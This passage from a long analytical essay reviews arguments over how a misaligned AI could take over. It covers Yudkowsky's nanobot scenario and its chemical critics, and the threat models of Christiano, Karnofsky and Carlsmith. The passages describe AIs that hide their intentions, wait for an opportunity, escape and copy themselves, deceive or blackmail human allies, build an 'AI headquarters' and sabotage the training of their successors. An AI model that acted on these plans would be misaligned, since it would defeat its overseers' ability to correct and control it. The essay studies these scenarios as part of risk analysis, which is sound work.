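Yudkowsky had said for years that living things are weak because proteins are held together by van der Waals forces, very weak attractions between molecules that he compared to static cling. titotal replied that this was wrong. A protein is a chain of amino acids joined by covalent bonds. A mixture of weaker forces keeps the chain folded, especially hydrogen bonds, which are generally much stronger than van der Waals forces. Some proteins also have covalent bonds holding the folds together. titotal worried that anybody with a background in chemistry or biology would hear the phrase "covalently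 bonded equivalents of biology" and stop listening.

Yudkowsky defended himself in the LessWrong discussion *why yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* by arguing that a material is only as strong as its weakest link, just as steel beams joined with Scotch tape are only as strong as the tape. He wanted to explain to ordinary people why a diamond blade cuts flesh, and thought the strong bonds inside a protein were irrelevant if other bonds gave way first. He conceded that bone doesn't fit this explanation well. Its bonds are individually about as strong as those in diamond, and he thought it was weaker mainly because its structure is irregular and full of fault lines.

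Other readers complicated the comparison with diamond. Diamond is much harder than bone, but an ordinary diamond is brittle and may shatter under a blow that bone would survive. Yudkowsky admitted he hadn't expected this. One reader found that some engineered diamonds are tougher than bone. Another, a physicist, estimated that the best possible carbon composite would beat bone, tooth or spider silk by a factor of less than ten, far less than the hundredfold difference in bond strength that Yudkowsky had cited.

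titotal was right about the chemistry, and Yudkowsky was right that a designer could use stronger materials than flesh. But strength isn't all a tiny machine needs. An enzyme can hold a molecule with weak bonds, help it react and then let it go, and letting go was exactly what the simulated germanium tool found difficult. A machine with only strong bonds might be very tough and still bad at making things.

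### Would a nanobot have to become a cell?

Another LessWrong writer argued in 2023 that grey goo is unlikely because any self-copying microscopic machine would have to work much like a living cell. A machine that feeds itself has to control many chemical reactions, so it needs molecules that, like enzymes, bind particular chemicals and change shape during the reaction. Such molecules need some weak bonds, so they fall apart at high temperatures. The machine also needs liquid inside it to keep its parts from sticking together, and water is by far the best liquid for this.

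The chemicals needed to build diamond at ordinary temperatures are so reactive that they would destroy any enzyme, so the work would have to happen in a vacuum. The writer thought that a microscopic machine could not maintain a vacuum while moving materials in and out, because gas would leak in and pumping it out would take too much energy. Robot arms would not help much either. Enzymes flop about violently at room temperature, so an arm with an enzyme on the end couldn't place atoms accurately. And if the machine needs enzymes anyway, there is little reason not to use a bacterium instead.

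Drexler's defenders replied that this ignored his actual designs, in which a tool positions each atom directly and doesn't need an enzyme to select the right one. They also suggested that a machine could use biology to grow and gather materials and a dry, rigid system to make the few parts that biology can't.

The 2026 experiments support each side on a different point. The molecules that placed the carbon were small rigid cages, nothing like enzymes, so positional chemistry can work without enzymes. But the experiments required a high vacuum and extreme cold. The silicon-removing molecule also worked at 77 kelvin, but that is still about −196 °C. A factory could supply those conditions, but it is much harder to see how a nanobot drifting on the wind could.

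### What could a million superintelligences do?

titotal's 60 years assumed that humans would be doing the research. Kokotajlo thought this missed the point, since the scenario is about what AI could do. He had given a million superintelligences even odds of success within a few years, but only 5% for a diamondoid nanofactory, because some other material would probably be good enough and much easier to work with.

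He reached these figures by asking what would limit the superintelligences. He thought it would probably be computing power for simulations or data from experiments, rather than clever ideas. He and titotal agreed that a galactic empire of superintelligences working for a million years would almost certainly succeed if the machine was possible at all. A million superintelligences working for a few years would have far fewer resources, but far more than human researchers have ever had. Nobody knows where the amount of work needed falls between what human researchers have done and what the empire could do, so he spread his probabilities across that whole range.

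titotal thought experiments would be the bottleneck. A program learning Go can play a hundred thousand games a minute, but a good quantum simulation can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and in a laboratory somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and work out what went wrong last time. Human staff would be too slow for this, titotal thought, and so would building an automated laboratory to replace them.

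Kokotajlo answered that people would only be the AI's hands, so the work needn't go at a human pace. He thought the superintelligences, with "an obedient human nation of servants", might build the laboratory in less than a year, or a couple of years at most. titotal asked whether someone in that nation would tip off the rest of the world. If the AI could control minds well enough to prevent that, it would hardly need nanotechnology. titotal also doubted that a million AIs would all cooperate, when some might do better by betraying the plan to humans.

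Kokotajlo said that he had never claimed the work would be secret, and that secrecy would probably make it significantly harder. This is a large concession, because the AI in *AGI Ruin* works in secret, with mail-order proteins and one unwitting helper. Kokotajlo's 50% estimate was for a national research programme, so even someone who accepts all of his reasoning should give Yudkowsky's story a lower figure.

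Some of titotal's case is out of date. In 2023, AI mainly helped titotal write code and bureaucratic applications, and today's systems can do far more of a computational scientist's work. titotal also called it "a very wild claim" when Kokotajlo said a million superintelligences would probably exist by 2030, and three years of rapid progress have made it less wild. The point about experiments has held up better. CBN's researchers had good calculations and still had to try the reaction hundreds of times to learn which bond would break. An AI could choose better experiments and run the microscope day and night, but it would still have to do the experiments.

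### Possible, soon, or necessary?

Cells prove that self-copying microscopic machines are possible. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an online essay, points out that human bodies also prove such machines can build large and useful things. A gram of DNA can hold roughly 215 petabytes of data, enough for the plans of a great many power stations and chip factories. The essay accepts that engineered life might multiply more slowly than grey goo. In principle, somebody could very likely design something better than a bacterium. It is much less certain that it could be diamondoid and work in the open air.

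But giving up diamondoid creates a problem for the nanobot story. Muireall, another commenter on titotal's article, noted that stiffness is supposed to let these machines place every atom reliably. With softer materials, parts drift, steps sometimes fail, and the machine needs repair and recycling systems, much like a cell. The most believable version is therefore also the one most like an unusually nasty germ. That might be bad enough, but it is a weaker basis for claiming that human bodies would have no defence.

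Nobody has good evidence on whether an AI could build such machines soon. The work on silicon makes rapid progress easier to imagine, and an AI working openly, with its own laboratories and plenty of willing helpers, might get far in a few years. An AI that had to hide would have a much harder time. Kokotajlo's even odds seem defensible as a rough guess for the open project. Yudkowsky's secret version looks unlikely to work within a few years, and its critics were right that he made it sound far too easy.

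The case for AI risk doesn't depend on whether the critics were right about the science. titotal claimed only to have investigated one proposed weapon, and the writer who dismissed grey goo said that a superintelligent AI might still take over or kill most of humanity by other means. Yudkowsky prefers nanotechnology to, say, a pandemic as an example because a virus would not replace the people who keep an AI's computers running. He suggests that the AI could repurpose algae to build what it needs. But ordinary robots and factories could also do this, though more slowly, and chemists don't object to those.

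## What did Karnofsky, Christiano and Carlsmith write instead?

Before the mockery of 2023, Christiano, Karnofsky and Carlsmith had all described AIs that take over using computers, money, robots, weapons and human helpers. Christiano published his main account in March 2019. Carlsmith was circulating a draft of his by April 2021, and Karnofsky's came out on 9 June 2022, the same month as *AGI Ruin*. None of them insisted that everyone would die, so their scenarios didn't need to include a weapon that could reach every person on Earth.

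### Christiano's whimper and bang

Christiano began *What failure looks like* with the scenario he wanted to replace, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thought this was probably wrong, though he expected something closer to it if AI improved fast enough. In his own story, companies and governments have already put AI to work throughout the economy before anything goes badly wrong. The story has two parts, one ending in a gradual catastrophe and the other in a sudden one.

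The whimper comes from training AI on things that are easy to measure. It is easier to get Bob to vote for Alice, by testing different messages, than to help him decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because there is no quick way to check whether that help worked. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap between what people can measure and what they care about. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints, at first perhaps by reducing crime. Eventually the AI would suppress complaints, hide the force's failures and give people a false sense of security. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, while their advisers manipulated them into believing their money was making a difference.

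For a while, people would fix the worst of these problems by choosing better measures. Then the system would become too complicated for humans to repair, so they would have to leave repairs to AIs that were themselves chasing measurable goals. Countries that held back would fall behind economically and militarily. Many people would have a vague sense that something had gone wrong, but they would also be getting richer, and intellectuals would argue over whether things were good or bad. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that humanity had lost control.

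Christiano's "bang" scenario adds AIs that seek influence. Developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting it and keeping the changes that improve its performance. An AI that wants influence has a reason to perform well, because developers deploy the AIs that do. Testing whether it seems nice doesn't help much, since seeming nice then becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such AIs, but he thought it very plausible that it would do so by default.

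At first these AIs would make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally something would go wrong, such as an automated company running off with the money. People might become so good at stopping small failures that they never saw a medium-sized one, which could have frightened them into doing more. Eventually people would depend on automated systems so heavily that they couldn't recover if many failed together. Christiano called this a correlated automation failure and thought it would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong, and the disruption would push others into situations unlike any they had trained for, making them go wrong too. The AIs that wanted influence would then have more to gain from controlling the aftermath than from continuing to behave. He also described a bloodless version, in which military leaders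 give an order one day and find that no person or machine obeys it.

### The missing robot armies

Readers can easily miss that the bang involves military force. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Karnofsky later thanked for his help, complained in the comments under Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) that the wording misled readers into thinking there were no robot armies. His example was a Vox article in which Dylan Matthews took "influence" to mean skill at persuading people.

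Christiano agreed that Vox had misread him. He had meant "influence" to include control of the military, and he conceded that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He expected a robot takeover to follow soon after the slow loss of control, perhaps within about a year.

He had deliberately kept the armies in the background. He thought that the mistake that mattered would be long past by the time robots were killing everyone, and that a sensible person who heard only about the killing would react with disbelief. He also worried that killer robots make the alignment problem look too easy. Developers can probably train an AI not to do things that look terrible on video, but they could do that without knowing how to make it pursue what people really want. And he wanted a story set in something close to business as usual, so that people who doubted that AI would advance explosively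 couldn't dismiss the whole danger for that reason.

In March 2019 Christiano was already thinking about which scenarios people would find unbelievable, though he also believed the less dramatic one was more accurate. Shulman agreed that the early mistakes matter, but thought Christiano had described them at the expense of the ending. I think Matthews's misreading supports Shulman, because a professional journalist read the post and missed the army.

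Another commenter, Wei Dai, thought the picture Christiano had rejected was still quite plausible. An AI might still leap ahead if the last piece needed to build AGI was found when there was already a lot of spare computing power. Wei Dai also worried that any one vivid story would stick in people's minds and crowd out the other ways AI could go wrong. Christiano answered that a sudden leap would make his problems worse without changing their broad outline.

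By December 2021 Christiano was describing the same loss of control as a result of people delegating their work to AIs. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about research on AI risk, he imagined 100 billion AI "employees" doing that work. Humans would have no other way to get it done, and the AIs could stop them from taking it back. By then, almost all the world's workers would be AIs that didn't want the change reversed.

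### Killing people "in more boring ways"

Christiano answered *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, posted in June 2022. He listed 19 points of agreement and a longer set of disagreements, most of which he stated without argument. The second disagreement is about nanotechnology.

He granted that Yudkowsky's story is what would happen if someone were magically given an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it. But he thought this was very unlikely to happen, because developers would build less powerful AIs first. Before any AI could defeat humanity decisively with nanotechnology, other AIs would "either kill humans in more boring ways" or radically advance human research.

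If the earlier AIs killed nobody and helped scientists instead, an AI capable of building nanobots would arrive in a world with far better science than today's, and probably better defences. Christiano was therefore saying that nanobots would almost certainly not be the first sign of trouble in a world that otherwise looked like 2022. He was not predicting that a massacre by more ordinary means would come first.

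This depends on AI improving fairly gradually, and Christiano also expected people to see the improvement. Yudkowsky often imagined AIs that hide what they can do while they wait for a chance to strike. Christiano replied that developers constantly train AIs to do impressive things. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts an AI in small steps towards better performance, so it should weed out any AI that holds back. He therefore expected that by the time an AI could develop molecular nanotechnology, an earlier one would have openly done something slightly less impressive. He also expected AI to improve itself through ordinary research, with AIs gradually doing more of the work, and saw no threshold at which one became smart enough to take off by itself.

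That is a strong argument against the possibility of an AI hiding its abilities throughout training, but a much weaker one against an AI that works hard and hides its intentions. Christiano did not claim otherwise. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a catastrophe could well look like an abrupt "coup", leaving people little opportunity to resist. He complained that people kept replacing this possibility with more boring stories that fitted their view of the world. He said they also tended to think about accidents that seemed more realistic and less like science fiction, even though those were much less likely to threaten humanity's existence.

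Christiano was therefore calling only the weapon "boring." The outcome could be as bad as in Yudkowsky's version, and nearly as sudden. He didn't think it mattered much whether people had already put AI in charge of killer robots. Doing so might speed up a coup, but he guessed that a world in which AI only did research was less than a year away from one in which it controlled robots everywhere.

### Karnofsky's arithmetic

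Karnofsky set out his version in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He was writing for people who could imagine someone misusing AI but found the idea of AI going to war with humans "comical and wild". By "defeat" he meant that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everybody. He put off the question of why they would want to, and asked readers to suppose that, for some weird reason, people kept designing AIs that worked together to overthrow humanity.

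He first recapped Bostrom's case that a superintelligence could overpower humanity. He thought this would convince many readers, and told them they could skip the next part. He mentioned nanotechnology only in a footnote, which points to a box on the subject in an essay on the blog Wait But Why.

He then dropped the assumption of superintelligence. He argued that AIs might win even if they were no more capable than people and could do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer, because there could be so many of them.

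The argument relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it afterwards. Computer scientists measure this work in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one step of arithmetic. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague at Open Philanthropy, who used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing a transformative AI would need. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The computing used for training could then run a single copy for:

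10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounded to 300 million. The AI's owner could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky wrote that this would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, or 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

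The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same machines could run about 317 million copies. If the company had trained the AI in three months on four times as many machines, it could run about 1.3 billion.

The result is quite sensitive to the assumptions. Karnofsky assumed that running each copy would take a tenth as much computing as Cotra's central estimate. Using her estimate and changing nothing else would leave about 30 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. He had chosen figures for an AI that arrived fairly soon, around 2036, and noted that a later date would mean even more copies. An AI that arrived sooner, after much less training, could start with far fewer. If training took a thousandth as much computing and each copy still took the same amount to run, the company could run only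 about 300,000 copies for a year, enough for an extraordinary research laboratory but far fewer than the number of humans.

Karnofsky called his figure "just a starting point", and his case depends more on how the number of copies could grow from there. The AIs could earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on the computers they had. Ten doublings would turn 300,000 copies into about 300 million. In a 2023 interview he said that if twice as many AIs could make AI twice as efficient again, no one could tell where the process would end. He accepted that the need for real-world experiments and construction would slow some of this down, but thought it would slow some fields only a little.

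### A headquarters for AIs

People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky answered this in an appendix, which he presented as an example of how things might go.

Karnofsky expected people to do most of the work of putting AIs in a position to seize power. Companies would run huge numbers of AIs because it was profitable, and over time would let them help run businesses, drive vehicles and perhaps operate military drones. A few AIs would cause trouble, but most would behave while they waited for an opportunity. He compared them to a population that mostly avoids small, doomed uprisings until it has a real chance of winning a revolution together. He referred readers to *What failure looks like* for more on this kind of scenario.

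The AIs would be vulnerable as long as most of their servers were in a few places that humans could attack or shut down. They would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could safely run servers and factories, do research and build robots and other military equipment. Human allies could own it on paper. The AIs might deceive or threaten some of these allies, and honestly promise others better treatment once AIs were in charge. They might instead hide inside a company that thought the AIs were working for it, or make a deal with a government.

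In Karnofsky's scenario, an AI headquarters might grow strong enough that people would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. AIs elsewhere could then join in. They might win by building overwhelming amounts of military equipment, disabling everyone else's, or developing new weapons, such as biological ones.

He thought a cautious world would not necessarily be safer. If people ran only a few human-level AIs, there would still be plenty of computers that could run more. Shulman called this "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped could copy itself, find a few human allies and earn the money to rent more machines. From outside, it might look like an ordinary group of people running a trading firm.

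Front companies, bribery and revolutions are all familiar, so readers don't have to believe in a strange machine. But the story assumes that a great many AIs would cooperate without any of them warning humans, an assumption titotal later doubted in the case of Kokotajlo's million superintelligences. Karnofsky supposed this cooperation at the outset, and in 2025 he named coordination between AIs at different companies as one of the main obstacles they might face.

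In a July 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), Karnofsky explained why he argued from the number of AIs. He said people could argue endlessly about whether a giant brain would instantly see how to build superweapons and talk anyone into anything. He found it much less uncertain that developers could copy an AI as capable as a human. He said anyone who doubted superintelligence should "just forget about it", because the case for extreme concern didn't need it. He still thought worries about superintelligence might be right, but said they "can sideline people". Rob Wiblin, the host, partly blamed himself for how rarely people had heard the argument from numbers. The interview came out a month after Torres's article, but Karnofsky had already written in June 2022 that the danger didn't rely on superintelligence.

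In the same interview, Karnofsky doubted that a takeover would kill everyone. AIs expanding through the galaxy could leave humans one planet while giving up very little, and they might have some reason to do it. He knew that people at Yudkowsky's institute felt sure that everyone would die, but he had tried and failed to understand why. Because he doubted that everyone would die, he had less need for nanobots in his scenarios.

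### Carlsmith's list

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is longer and more cautious. He describes a catastrophe in which roughly all humans permanently lose power without choosing to. Most of them could still be alive, and the cause could be a single AI or many competing ones. He points out that chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run, even though no single human rules it.

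Carlsmith also used chimpanzees to explain how AIs might get power in the first place. He imagined chimps clever enough to design vaccines, win elections for their users or make a billion dollars. They would help if people set up their incentives properly, but in some circumstances they would seize power for themselves. In a pandemic, somebody would be strongly tempted to use them anyway, and anyone who refused might lose out to a rival who used them. Carlsmith thought people might treat AI in much the same way, even if they knew about the risk.

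Other writers had tended to assume that AI would become dangerous in one sudden leap. Carlsmith distinguished five versions of this idea, including very fast progress, one group getting far ahead of the rest, and an AI that repeatedly improves itself. He thought any of them could make things worse but didn't assume that any would happen. The nanobot story, by contrast, depends on an AI getting far ahead.

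Carlsmith listed eleven things that could help or hinder an AI trying to take over. It might hack into computers, steal or earn money, and get more computing power to run copies of itself. It might pay, persuade or blackmail people to work for it, or interfere in politics. It could control automated factories, laboratories and weapons much more easily than ones that needed human workers. For destruction, he mentioned biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, armed drones, and attacks on what people need to survive, such as food and water. But he also thought that an AI might gain most of its power peacefully, by selling things people wanted.

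His list doesn't mention nanobots. The closest he came was "new types of advanced weaponry" and very precise automated manufacturing, which could include nanobots but don't depend on them. He warned that any discussion of this kind, including his own, would be speculative, incomplete and "science-fiction-y", so that label can't explain why he chose hacked drones over nanobots.

Carlsmith listed these mechanisms to be concrete and to show that wanting power is a long way from getting it. An AI that is good at hacking still has to beat the defences of its own time, which other AIs may have strengthened. Chip factories cost billions of dollars. Inventing a new technology can take laboratories, workers and physical experiments, which are slow and hard to hide. Two years after Carlsmith's draft, titotal made much the same point about nanotechnology, but Carlsmith applied it to every technology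 an AI might need. This makes his report less frightening than *AGI Ruin* but harder to dismiss.

Carlsmith thought people might well stop a misbehaving AI. If a laboratory catches one trying to open a Bitcoin wallet, it can shut the AI down, whereas an AI that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to remove. A frightening failure might also lead to new laws or even a worldwide ban on some systems. Accidents had led countries to cut back on nuclear power, and people had mostly avoided human cloning for ethical reasons. Climate change made him less hopeful, because it was still getting worse when he wrote, even though scientists had first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were reaching a consensus by the 1980s. He also expected fewer warnings from cleverer AIs, since they could better predict which misbehaviour people would catch.

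### Whirling knives

In May 2023, a few weeks after the *TIME* op-ed, Carlsmith published a more personal essay on predictable updating about AI risk. He described how he had struggled to believe in the danger emotionally, even after he took the arguments seriously. When he first heard about it in 2013, from someone at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*, but the other man didn't laugh.

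Carlsmith could picture a nuclear war or a plague, but for AI he had only nanobots, and "I wasn't good at imagining nano-bots." Later, while working at the institute, he asked someone in the kitchen late one night how he should imagine an AI killing everyone. The man said "whirling knives", which didn't help. Carlsmith mentioned diamondoid bacteria alongside the knives as another example of what made the subject feel unreal to him.

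He worked on AI risk professionally and accepted much of the argument, but its best-known illustration did not move him. He did not say that this was why he left nanobots out of his report.

He had once thought the feeling of unreality was an important signal, and that if he wasn't convinced at a gut level, perhaps he should be more sceptical intellectually. By 2023 he trusted that feeling much less, partly because people are bad at imagining unfamiliar things at a gut level before they happen. He quoted the AI researcher Katja Grace, who compared calling AI risk abstract to calling the Second World War abstract in 1935. A young man who signs up for a war may know that friends will die beside him, but he doesn't feel it until he gets there. People also find it hard to believe in their own deaths, which is not evidence that they won't die.

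His other reason was that he kept being surprised, at a gut level, by things he had expected. He had long assumed that chatbots would improve quickly, but part of him was still shocked when he tried the latest ones. A paper about 25 AI characters living together in a simulated town made it feel more likely to him that he was living in a simulation, even though a friend had told him months earlier that such simulations were coming and he hadn't doubted it.

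Carlsmith used a worked example to show how this can distort an estimate. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, which did not exist yet, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate should be:

(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.42, or 42%

But the frightening AI is still far away, so they may guess that seeing it would raise their estimate only to 20%. That makes their overall estimate now (0.8 × 0.2) + (0.2 × 0.1), or 18%. When the AI arrives and scares them more than they had imagined, their estimate jumps to 50%, although they had always thought such an AI would probably come.

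He believed he had made this mistake himself. In his report he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if that AI exists. He had in effect predicted that, faced with machines better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he would feel about 92% sure that things would be fine. On reflection he expected to be much more scared.

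Thinking consistently also limits how much people should expect their own minds to change. They should never give more than a 50% chance to their estimate doubling, or more than 10% to it growing tenfold. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should be at least 90% sure that they will never come to think it is 10%. Carlsmith applied the same rule to people nearly certain of doom, who should be just as confident that they will never find much reason for hope.

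This is a good argument against dismissing AI risk because it feels unreal, but it is much weaker for nanobots. Carlsmith's gut was wrong about chatbots even though he already had good evidence that they would improve, whereas nobody in 2023 had comparable evidence that an AI could soon build diamondoid bacteria. A sense of unreality is weak evidence in either case, so we still have to judge nanobots on the chemistry. Carlsmith still thought his gut could be an important signal, and admitted that even now nanobots belonged to an abstract part of his mind, away from the dirty car he could see outside his window.

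### An AI that waits

By 2025, Karnofsky had joined the AI company Anthropic and his examples had changed. In a July interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he considered what an AI about as capable as a human should do if it wanted to take over eventually. He said that his takeover stories featured bioweapons "a lot less" than others he had read online.

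Karnofsky's starting point was that the AI should do nothing. The Onion, a satirical newspaper, once reported an al-Qaeda plot to sit back and enjoy the collapse of the United States, and he thought an AI could follow the same plan. It would be as helpful and honest as possible and never give anyone a reason to distrust it. People would make AI more powerful without the AI having to conspire, and they would put it in charge of more and more, so it might be writing everyone's code by the time it acted.

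Christiano's objection to AIs that lie in wait doesn't apply to this AI, because it does impressive work the whole time and so training wouldn't weed it out. But Wiblin raised the problem that its makers may replace it with a newer model that doesn't share its goals. Karnofsky agreed that this would put the AI under time pressure. Its best option might then be to interfere quietly with the training of its successors, or to sabotage research that could expose it. He thought people should watch most closely for this kind of tampering.

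In 2022 Karnofsky had used bioweapons as an example of what an AI headquarters might develop. He now thought that releasing one would be among the worst things an AI could do, short of some science-fictional disease far deadlier than any known pandemic. It would not put the AI in charge of anything, and it would make people furious and alert while they could still shut the AI down. He suggested that an AI might do better to befriend large numbers of people and build a political movement against the unfair treatment of AIs. He kept the headquarters idea in a smaller form, as a safe place where an AI could make plans and strike deals with other AIs. He admitted that everyone who told these stories was making things up, and that they would probably all look somewhat silly.

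Carlsmith's argument has changed less. He too moved to Anthropic, where his new job was to help design the character of its AI, Claude (Carlsmith 2025, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*). He also restated his case for AI risk in 2025. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, treats his restatement as a leading version of the case and reproduces it with two modifications. The premises of this version don't mention weapons. They are that people will have strong incentives to build powerful AIs, that aligning them will be difficult, and that some of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.

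## Why did some advocates decline to name a mechanism?

Yudkowsky told stories about nanobots for years, but he also argued that nobody should need such stories. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* records a six-minute talk from 2023 in which he said he could predict who would win a conflict between humanity and a smarter AI, but not how it would go. He compared this to losing a chess game to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. If he knew where Stockfish would move, he could play that well himself.

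Advocates who argue that AI could defeat humanity, but don't say how, usually defend their argument with this analogy. Others left out the mechanism for different reasons. The organisers of a one-sentence warning wanted signatures from experts who disagreed about the details, and the physicist Michael Nielsen thought a truly convincing scenario might be dangerous to publish.

### Losing to Stockfish

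Yudkowsky rarely got to stop at the chess analogy, because people kept asking for specifics. The TED host asked him to describe one or two possibilities. He first explained why this was hard by imagining someone sending the plans for an air conditioner back to the 11th century. Craftsmen might build it, but the cold air would surprise them, because the machine uses a relation between temperature and pressure unknown to them.

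He then gave examples anyway, starting with an extremely persuasive AI and then a virus that gives people a cold and leaves them easier to persuade. His last examples were machines held together by stronger chemical bonds than flesh, such as artificial blood cells that store oxygen in tiny sapphire vessels. He warned that the further he went, the harder it would be to follow him.

James Phillips, a neuroscientist who had advised the British prime minister on science, pressed the same point that July. In *‘We need to be terrified for our lives’* (Phillips and Yudkowsky, 2023), he asked why an AI would kill everyone and added, "And how, even, could it?" Yudkowsky answered that a much smarter AI would probably start copying itself and would need fusion power stations to run all the copies. With enough power stations, he said, waste heat would boil the oceans before the hydrogen ran out.

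This describes the outcome but not how an AI would reach it. Anyone can work out that enough power stations would overheat the planet, regardless of who builds them or how. Phillips doubted that an AI could get to the point of owning them.

### What chess leaves out

It is quite true that you can forecast a winner without knowing any of the moves. Chess players do it with Elo ratings, which they calculate from past results. If one player's rating is higher by *d* points, that player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

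1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess, an Elo rating lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. The formula uses no information about openings or endgames, but it needs a long record of games, and there is no record of superintelligences fighting humanity. Yudkowsky's nearest substitute is the rise of humans, who had no sharp claws but made iron weapons. That is a single case, involving different species and a very long time.

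Chess players also start with equal armies. Stockfish would lose to an ordinary club player if it had only a king and a pawn against a full set. Humans would begin the conflict with all the power stations, soldiers and laboratories, and Phillips argued that power depends on things like who trusts whom and who has physical access to what. Yudkowsky replied with a game in which Garry Kasparov beat about 30,000 people online, coordinated by four grandmasters. The game is a good example of one mind out-thinking a crowd, but both sides started with the same pieces. Karnofsky's estimate of how many AI workers there could be addresses the imbalance more directly, because it tries to measure the size of the AI side.

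A chess program can play millions of practice games against itself because it knows the rules completely. Phillips pointed out that a lot of human knowledge comes from trying things in the real world, and thought people would notice an AI practising manipulation on them. Yudkowsky said they wouldn't notice if the AI had already broken into another computer and built a smaller copy of itself there, because nobody would be watching there.

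Nielsen (2023) treats this problem most fully in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, an essay written as an imaginary interview. He asked what someone could work out with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power. They might deduce that DNA was possible, but not that humans are made with it, because that is an accident of history they could learn only by looking. Nielsen had once claimed that a superintelligence in 1800 couldn't have arrived at nuclear weapons by thought alone. The writer Gwern Branwen answered that it could have inferred from the Sun alone that enormous explosions were possible. They can both be right, because a superintelligence could suspect that a bomb was possible without being close to building one.

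Nielsen expected an AI to do much better where people already have accurate theories. Public-key cryptography, for example, was an entirely new phenomenon that followed from familiar ideas about computing. I think the chess analogy therefore works best for tasks like breaking into computers, since software follows rules that an AI can study and test in private. Building a new kind of microscopic machine is much less like chess, as the people placing carbon atoms on silicon found over several hundred attempts.

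In one respect, though, the real world may be worse than chess for the weaker side. Chess players know all the pieces, whereas the craftsmen with the air conditioner were dealing with a law of nature they didn't know about.

The chess analogy also assumes that the opponent is trying to beat you. Stockfish plays to win because its programmers designed it to. Yudkowsky had separate arguments that an AI would end up opposed to people, and someone who rejects those has no reason to find the analogy convincing. People can also refuse to play, and Yudkowsky was asking them to do the equivalent by not building such an AI.

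### Twenty-two words

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that it called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two of the three researchers who had shared a Turing Award for the work behind modern AI also signed, but the third, LeCun, had not.

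Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was only 22 words long so that it could unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks or what to do about them. For example, he hadn't wanted to push a menu of 30 possible interventions, because "it dilutes the message." The statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), gave another reason: people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion.

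*Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reported that Hendrycks sent journalists a list of "numerous pathways" to disaster, including bioweapons. The organisers' reason for leaving out the mechanism therefore wasn't that they thought it unknowable. Without a named mechanism, a signatory who worried about engineered diseases could sign alongside one who worried about a robot coup, and neither had to endorse the other's scenario.

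Hendrycks said it was a common misconception, even among people who work on AI, that only a handful of "doomers" were worried. The long list of signatures was a good answer to that, but it is not evidence for any particular way that AI could kill everyone. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war also raised the awkward question of how AI would kill people, since everybody knows roughly how a virus or a bomb does. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, Hendrycks called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists were having before the atomic bomb, but those scientists were discussing a chain reaction, which they could analyze with calculations.

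Reporters noticed immediately that some advocates didn't name a mechanism. Roose wrote that researchers "sometimes stop short of explaining how" AI would cause disruption on such a scale. A June *New York Times* article, reprinted in the Oman Observer, called the year's warnings "notably light on details".

### Nielsen's three paradoxes

Nielsen took the risk seriously but thought the arguments on both sides were weak. He came to believe this was mostly no one's fault. He described three "persuasion paradoxes" that would make the case hard to argue even if everyone were doing their best.

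The best-known paradox is that the most persuasive argument would be a detailed, believable route to extinction, but anyone who worked one out would be helping to bring it about. Nielsen's example was an antimatter bomb. Instructions that let almost anyone build one cheaply would be far more convincing than a remark that an AI might invent such instructions, but nobody should write them. He compared the situation to your boss asking you to make the case for firing you, when it would make sense to do the job badly on purpose. An AI investor had complained to him that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go bad. Nielsen understood the frustration, but wrote that "vagueness is something to celebrate and preserve."

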